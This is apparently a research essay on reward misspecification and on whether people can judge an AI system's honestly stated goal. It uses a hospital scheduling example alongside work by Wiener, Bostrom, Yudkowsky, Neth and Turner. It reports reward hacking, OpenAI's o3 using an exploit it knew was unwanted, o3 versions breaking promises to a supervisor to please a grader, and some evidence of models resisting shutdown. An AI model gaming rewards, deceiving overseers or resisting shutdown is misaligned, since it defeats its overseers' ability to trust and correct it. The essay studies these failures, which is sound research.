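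Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. They set the weights of six features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and revised them over four rounds. Sometimes the program chose the next situation, sometimes the researchers picked one at random, and sometimes they used the most crowded roads. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the road, and rewards written with the program's help led to the fewest violations in new situations.

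Crowded roads were a poor guide to where a reward would fail. Experts had often dealt with the obvious difficulties already, and the crowded situations resembled one another. Some of the most useful situations the program chose looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others, it broke none of the seven rules but drove in a way the experts disliked, for instance by narrowly missing another car, so a program that only looked for broken rules would have missed them.

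The experts did not have to think of these situations themselves, but the program can only choose from the situations it has. He and Dragan say the method works best if these cover everything the car will meet on the road. Their simulated roads contained stationary obstacles and other cars moving at constant speed, so no situation the program chose could have exposed a reward that fails when another driver brakes suddenly.

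### Known flaws and unknown ones

Lyu and colleagues took 13 of their patterns from one earlier paper and the last from another. Their method could help a designer decide which of these 14 to worry about first, but it could not identify a fifteenth. The designers of the NetHack task faced a different problem, because probably nobody had listed an agent that hallucinates the Oracle as a possible loophole. Ranking known flaws is a separate skill from discovering them, so success at ranking is weak evidence that anyone could have found the flaws in the first place.

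The same measurements might help with discovery in simple cases, however. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern took over with an exposure below 1.92. A pattern at that level earns about 30 rewards in the 4,000 answers that the team sampled before training:

$$4{,}000 \times \frac{1.92}{256} = 30.$$

This would also be true of an unlisted pattern. On hard problems, the graders that policies exploited accepted roughly a fifth of answers, so a designer would have about 800 accepted answers to read. Most should be ordinary attempts, and 30 copies of a strange answer would be hard to overlook. So a patient reader might find the first exploit before training, even without having thought of it.

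That works only if the exploit is already fairly common. The NetHack exploit would not have turned up in 4,000 games by an untrained agent, because the agent first had to learn to survive for thousands of turns. Longer training makes the problem worse, because rarer behaviours have time to become common and the policy learns to do things it originally couldn't. A reader also has to recognize the exploit, which is easy if a maths answer is just a brace but much harder if a long program does the wrong thing without any obvious sign.

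Designers can also use an optimizer to search for loopholes. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to look for flaws in a learned reward while a second model learned to spot the answers that exploited them. Such a search can find flaws that nobody has listed. If it finds none, a stronger optimizer might still find some, as the earlier failures on the NetHack task show.

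## From designers' surprises to goals stated by an AI

Suppose the managers of a hospital ask the AI system that schedules its operations what its goal is. The system answers, honestly, that it wants the average wait for an operation to be as short as possible. The managers understand every word of this, but they still have to decide whether the goal is dangerous. Designers' experience with their own objectives suggests that the managers could easily get it wrong. The argument has three premises:

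1. Designers knew their objectives completely.
2. They often failed to predict what optimizing those objectives would produce.
3. A person who learns an AI system's goal is no better placed to predict what pursuing it would produce.

If all three are true, the managers can understand an honestly stated goal and still miss its dangers. The argument assumes that the system tells the truth, so the managers would miss a danger only because they failed to work it out themselves.

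### Earlier versions of the argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Checkers programs that learned from experience could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

Wiener imagined a factory that makes as many bottles as it can. Its owner might go bankrupt from unsold stock before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning that game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but that the country would not survive.

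He worried mainly that a fast machine could finish its work before people understood it, even if they might be able to understand any machine they built sooner or later. If nobody can intervene once the machine has started, he wrote, people had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "perverse instantiation" to cases where an AI system satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* gives two examples. A system that has to make somebody smile might paralyse the person's face into a permanent smile. If people ask it to make them happy instead, which looks like an obvious repair, it might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of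 their brains. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to this part of the book, Bostrom was discussing failures that cause human extinction, after which people could not try again.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the same failure from the programmer's side. Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the website Arbital, imagines a programmer who is considering an objective $U$. The programmer thinks of several policies and works out that one of them, $\pi_1$, scores best on $U$. This policy also does well by $V$, which stands for what the programmer really values, so the objective seems safe. But the system searches a larger set of policies. That set includes one, $\pi_0$, that the programmer never considered, and

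$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] < \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ on $U$. The programmer understood $U$ and correctly compared the policies they considered, but they considered too few.

Yudkowsky's main example is a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI system should maximize how much better it becomes at compressing the data from its senses. A law of nature makes it possible to describe many observations in a few lines, so Schmidhuber expected this objective to encourage science, and art as well. In the discussion afterwards, Yudkowsky pointed out a much easier way to score well. The system could build a device that encrypts long strings of ones or zeros and later reveals the key. The encrypted data look random, so the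 system can't compress them until it gets the key. It can then describe them in a few symbols, which is an enormous gain in compression without any science or art.

Yudkowsky suggests that people miss such options because they automatically search for normal ones that they would like. The people who judged rules for capture the flag may have done something similar when they approved a rule once they had found a way to win.

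### One goal in two hospitals

The hospital's goal can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the hospital has a single operating theatre that never closes. One patient arrives every hour, each needing a one-hour operation, and the surgeons treat them all immediately. Then somebody arrives who needs an eight-hour operation. If the surgeons operate, eight other patients arrive before they finish. The theatre has no spare time to work off this backlog, so everybody who arrives from then on waits eight hours.

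If the long operation never happens, only one person waits. After $n$ days, that patient has waited $24n$ hours and the hospital has treated $24n$ others without delay. The average wait, counting everybody, is

$$\frac{24n}{24n + 1} \approx 1 \text{ hour.}$$

The system therefore does far better by never treating the patient. If the patient dies, the wait stops growing and the average improves further.

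Now suppose only 23 short operations are needed per day. The theatre then has one spare hour a day, so the backlog from the long operation clears in about eight days, and after that nobody waits. The table shows the approximate average wait over a year.

| Short operations per day | If the long operation happens on the first day | If it never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| 23 | 6 minutes | 1 hour |

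In the quieter hospital, the system does better by operating. The goal means the same thing in both hospitals, so the managers could not work out which one they were in by understanding the goal better. They would have to know how many patients arrive each day and think to compare treatment with no treatment.

They would also have to know what the system can do. If it can only change the order of operations, the calculation above covers the main risk. If it also handles referrals, it might require extra tests before patients officially join the waiting list. They would also need to know how hard the system pursues the goal. A system that accepted any average under a week, or whose goal also included patients' survival, would have no reason to leave anybody out.

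Finally, they would have to notice what the goal leaves out, such as how urgently each patient needs treatment. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, uses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020 to analyse what happens to such omitted features when a system maximizes a simplified goal. In this model, the state of the world is a list of features that all require resources, and the simplified goal includes only some of them. Maximizing the goal pushes every omitted feature down to its lowest possible level, because any resources still used for it could go to the features the goal includes.

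Whether this does harm overall depends on the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, people value the sum of happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$, and limited resources mean that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

A system that maximizes happiness alone reduces beauty to zero, which leaves $2^x = 19$, or $x \approx 4.25$. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with three units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with two of each. A judge who knew only that the goal was happiness could not tell whether pursuing it would improve the world.

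Neth also gives a condition under which maximizing the goal is sure to end badly. The condition is that the world now has some feature the goal leaves out, and that any world with the least possible amount of that feature would be worse than the present one, however good everything else was. The theorem concerns the long run and doesn't establish how quickly the damage comes. A judge can apply the condition without predicting what the system will do, but must still notice the missing feature and know how much it matters.

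### What the designers knew

The first premise, that designers knew their objectives completely, holds in fewer cases than it may seem. OpenAI had not devised the score in CoastRunners, and nobody at the company knew that the reward for its Nerdy personality favoured goblins. Other designers knew their objective but misjudged the environment, as Layzell did with his oscillator. Someone who knew more about the environment might have foreseen such an exploit.

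However, people who judge an AI system's goal will often have worse information than designers do. A patient designer could in principle read all of a simulator's rules, because somebody wrote them, but no such rules exist for a hospital or the wider world.

On the other hand, designers may foresee loopholes more easily in the real world, where they have lived all their lives, than in simulators, where many exploits depended on physics that nobody has experienced. No seeker in a real game of hide-and-seek can ride on a box by pulling at it. Hospital managers also know a good deal about how waiting lists go wrong. But such experience helps only with methods that people have already tried, and an AI system may find others.

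The Hungry Thirsty experiment best supports the first premise. Participants wrote the whole reward function and knew the rules of the environment, yet over half of their functions failed in at least one layout. The published rewards for self-driving cars that favoured a crash provide similar evidence. In both studies, people knew nearly everything they needed but did not work out the consequences.

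### Whether the designers were trying to predict

The second premise is that designers often failed to predict the results. This could mean that they predicted wrongly, or only that they made no prediction. Most of the evidence fits the second, weaker reading. Nearly all the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had relied on trial and error, which gives people little reason to look for loopholes before testing an objective. The evidence for "often" also comes mainly from the experiments, because collections of anecdotes leave out the objectives that worked.

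Some designers did look for exploits and still missed some, as METR did with its tasks and Krcah with his second measure of jumping. But there are few such cases, and none involved a large team that spent months searching because a mistake would have been disastrous. We can therefore infer little from the record about what designers could foresee if they had to.

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that trial and error works only when people notice a failure and survive it. Wiener compared an operator who lacks information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder. The patient's muscles are healthy but send back no reliable signal about the body's position, so the patient falls over. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch and not know when to use it.

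A system may also behave well during testing only because the harmful option is not available yet. Yudkowsky calls this a "context disaster". If the hospital's system could at first only reorder operations, and later gained control of referrals, a year of good results before the change would be no evidence of how it would handle referrals.

Neth discusses "chill optimization", a cautious form of trial and error in which people let a system pursue a simplified goal, watch how things are going overall, and stop it when they get worse. This does not require an exact measure of what people value. It would probably be enough for the hospital, where the managers could check the longest wait as well as the average and would find the neglected patient within days. But the method fails if the first serious failure is irreversible, or if the system resists being switched off. Neth notes some evidence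 of such resistance in current language models, though it is unclear how much is role-play.

So the second objection is strong for goals whose failures would be visible and easy to reverse, but weak for the goals that worried Bostrom. People would have to judge those goals before a system acts on them, and designers have had little practice at that because they have relied on trial and error.

### Advantages of a judge

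The third premise is that a person who learns an AI system's goal is no better placed to foresee loopholes than a designer is. This may be wrong, because the person can set out to find faults, take more time and ask colleagues for help. The person also has to find only one harmful way to pursue the goal that would work better than the harmless ones.

Yudkowsky's exchange with Schmidhuber supports this objection. Schmidhuber had thought about his objective longer than anyone else in the room, but in the discussion that followed, a listener acting as a suspicious judge named a loophole he had missed. The story comes from Yudkowsky, and no one built the system to test it, but the argument about encrypted data is easy to check and seems correct.

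The experiments on judges are less encouraging. People often misjudged the rules for capture the flag, and spending longer on them hardly helped. But most of these judges were beginners, and experts with months to work and a strong reason to be careful might do much better, though no study has tested this.

If the system is honest, as the argument assumes, the managers can also ask it how it plans to shorten the average wait and whether it would ever leave somebody untreated. Designers of simple systems could not ask such questions. In the busier hospital, an honest answer would reveal the problem at once. But a system can report only the plans it has already worked out, and it may find a better one next month. Honesty is also hard to train. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a system whose objective is to satisfy an evaluator may learn to simulate the evaluator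 instead of being honest, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training.

### Whether a capable system would take the goal literally

Many readers of Bostrom's examples respond that a superintelligent system would surely know that people who ask to be happy do not want electrodes in their brains. Some experts also consider him too pessimistic. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes Bostrom's view that making such a system behave ethically is especially difficult.

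Bostrom had already written that the system may well know what people meant, but that its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant. Language models have since provided some evidence that a system can know what people mean and still not do it. OpenAI's o3 told METR ten times out of ten that an exploit it had used was not what the user wanted. Many language models do, however, follow the spirit of most requests.

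A goal that a system reports about itself raises a further difficulty, because people, rather than the system, have to interpret the words. People seldom take one another literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a listener who hears that some of the apples are red and concludes that not all of them are. Hospital managers told that an AI scheduler's goal is shorter waits will likewise assume that the goal includes patients getting their operations, as it would for any human scheduler.

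If the system's words are shorthand for the ordinary human goal, the managers are right, and the goal is much less dangerous than the arithmetic alone would imply. But if the system wants a low average and nothing else, its statement is still true, and the managers have added a condition that the goal does not contain. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a judge would have to ask what the system would give up to reduce the average, and an honest system could answer.

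### Rewards and the goals of trained systems

Another weakness of the comparison with designers is that they misjudged objectives used to train a system, whereas a stated goal is something the trained system itself pursues. The training objective and the system's own goal may be very different. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce systems whose main aim is to get reward.

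Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to that action, probably something to do with recognizing and moving rubbish. The robot might later learn what the button does. But training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would try to seize it.

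Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward in training need not produce systems whose goal is reward, just as evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce humans who care about that above everything else. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies the reward. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a certain object, and the object is the only red thing in sight, then training favours a robot whose goal is to reach red things just as much as one whose goal is reward.

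The essay covers one family of reinforcement learning methods, and Turner said he had not yet analysed what changes when a system starts out as a language model. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he says he never meant to deny that specification gaming happens. A model can learn to exploit a test without caring about reward for its own sake. He now thinks systems that seek reward are somewhat more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

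If Turner is right, the argument from designers' surprises to an AI's stated goals is weaker. The optimizer that found the boat's lagoon made many attempts and reinforced whatever scored well. A system with a stated goal may pursue it only in some situations, alongside other goals, and without looking for the most extreme way to satisfy it. The hospital's system could pursue short waits roughly as a good manager does. But a capable system that plans towards a goal also searches for ways to achieve it, so the two cases may become more alike as systems get better at planning.

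Research on goal misgeneralization supports Turner's claim that the reward and the learned goal can differ. In goal misgeneralization, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Goal misgeneralization can happen even if the reward is correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert, shown as a red blob, did the same. The agent learned to follow the red blob. When the researchers substituted an expert that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, although it could observe that it was losing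 points.

The designers knew the reward but were wrong about the agent's goal, so an honest statement of that goal would have been very useful. If the agent had been able to tell them "I follow the red one", they could have worked out immediately what would happen with a bad guide. In this respect, a judge who knows a system's actual goal is better placed than a designer who knows only the reward, which counts against the third premise. The judge would still have to consider the possibility of a bad guide.

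Designers may be able to predict learned goals to some extent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Most of the agents first learned to find one object and then another. The researchers then tested the agents' preferences between 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training. The agents had consistent preferences, although nothing in the training had required this. For about 90 percent of the pairs that had not been used to work out the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

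The agents' goals generally depended more on shape than colour, and the agents still favoured features of the first object after learning to find the second. Someone who knew only the latest reward would therefore have been wrong about some agents' goals. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history using a simple model with only a few parameters, but they had designed the mazes to be easy to analyse.

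### When the goal is the grader's approval

Newer evidence suggests that some language models come to act on what they believe a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

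| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion (%) | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 24 |
| Later | 87 | 9 |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Setting the grader against the company was important to the design. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model whose goal was to please its developers might have inferred that they wanted whatever the grader rewarded.

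These results don't refute Turner's essay. They come from a model that had learned about graders and rewards from text before its reinforcement learning began. The researchers also count a model as reward-seeking whether the grader's approval is its final goal or a means to another goal. The later version of o3 was experimental and had no safety training, and the tendency grew more on some tasks than on others.

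A judge, though, would find a goal of this kind especially hard to assess. Suppose a system honestly says that it wants to do whatever its grader rewards. That statement is easy to understand, but it gives the judge almost no information about what the system will do. To predict that, the judge would have to know what the grader rewards, including the empty answers and broken programs it accepts by mistake. Designers have always had the same problem with their own objectives, so the third premise is most plausible here. The judge would also have to consider what the system will do when no grader is present, which the stated goal doesn't specify.

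### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People can draw either a modest conclusion from the argument, that understanding a stated goal is not enough to recognize its dangers, or a strong one, that people cannot judge such goals at all. The table shows how much of each premise each conclusion requires. The last row is an assumption that the original argument leaves unstated.

| Premise | Needed for the modest conclusion | Needed for the strong conclusion |
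|---|---|---|
| Designers knew their objectives | In some cases | In nearly all cases |
| They failed to predict the results | Sometimes | Nearly always, even when they searched |
| A judge is no better placed | Only in that the goal's meaning leaves out the same kinds of fact | In every way, including time, suspicion and tools |
| The system pursues its goal as hard as an optimizer pursues reward | No | Yes |

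The modest conclusion holds despite all the objections above. The two hospitals are enough to establish it. The same goal leads to treatment in one and neglect in the other, so whether the goal is dangerous must depend on something besides its meaning. The record of designers adds evidence that people often fail to supply the missing facts, or to work out what follows from them, even when they could.

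The evidence falls well short of supporting the strong conclusion. Nearly half of the participants in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote a reward function that worked in every layout, and practitioners judged reward functions well once a computer did some of the arithmetic. Someone raised a good objection to Schmidhuber's objective within minutes. And anyone who understands a stated goal such as releasing a deadly virus can see that it is dangerous.

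Judges can have firmer grounds for rejecting a goal than for approving one. A manager can reject the hospital's goal just by thinking of the patient who never gets an operation and doing a few lines of arithmetic. To approve it, the manager would need good reason to believe that the system would have no incentive to shorten the average in a harmful way, and failing to think of such a way is weak evidence of that.
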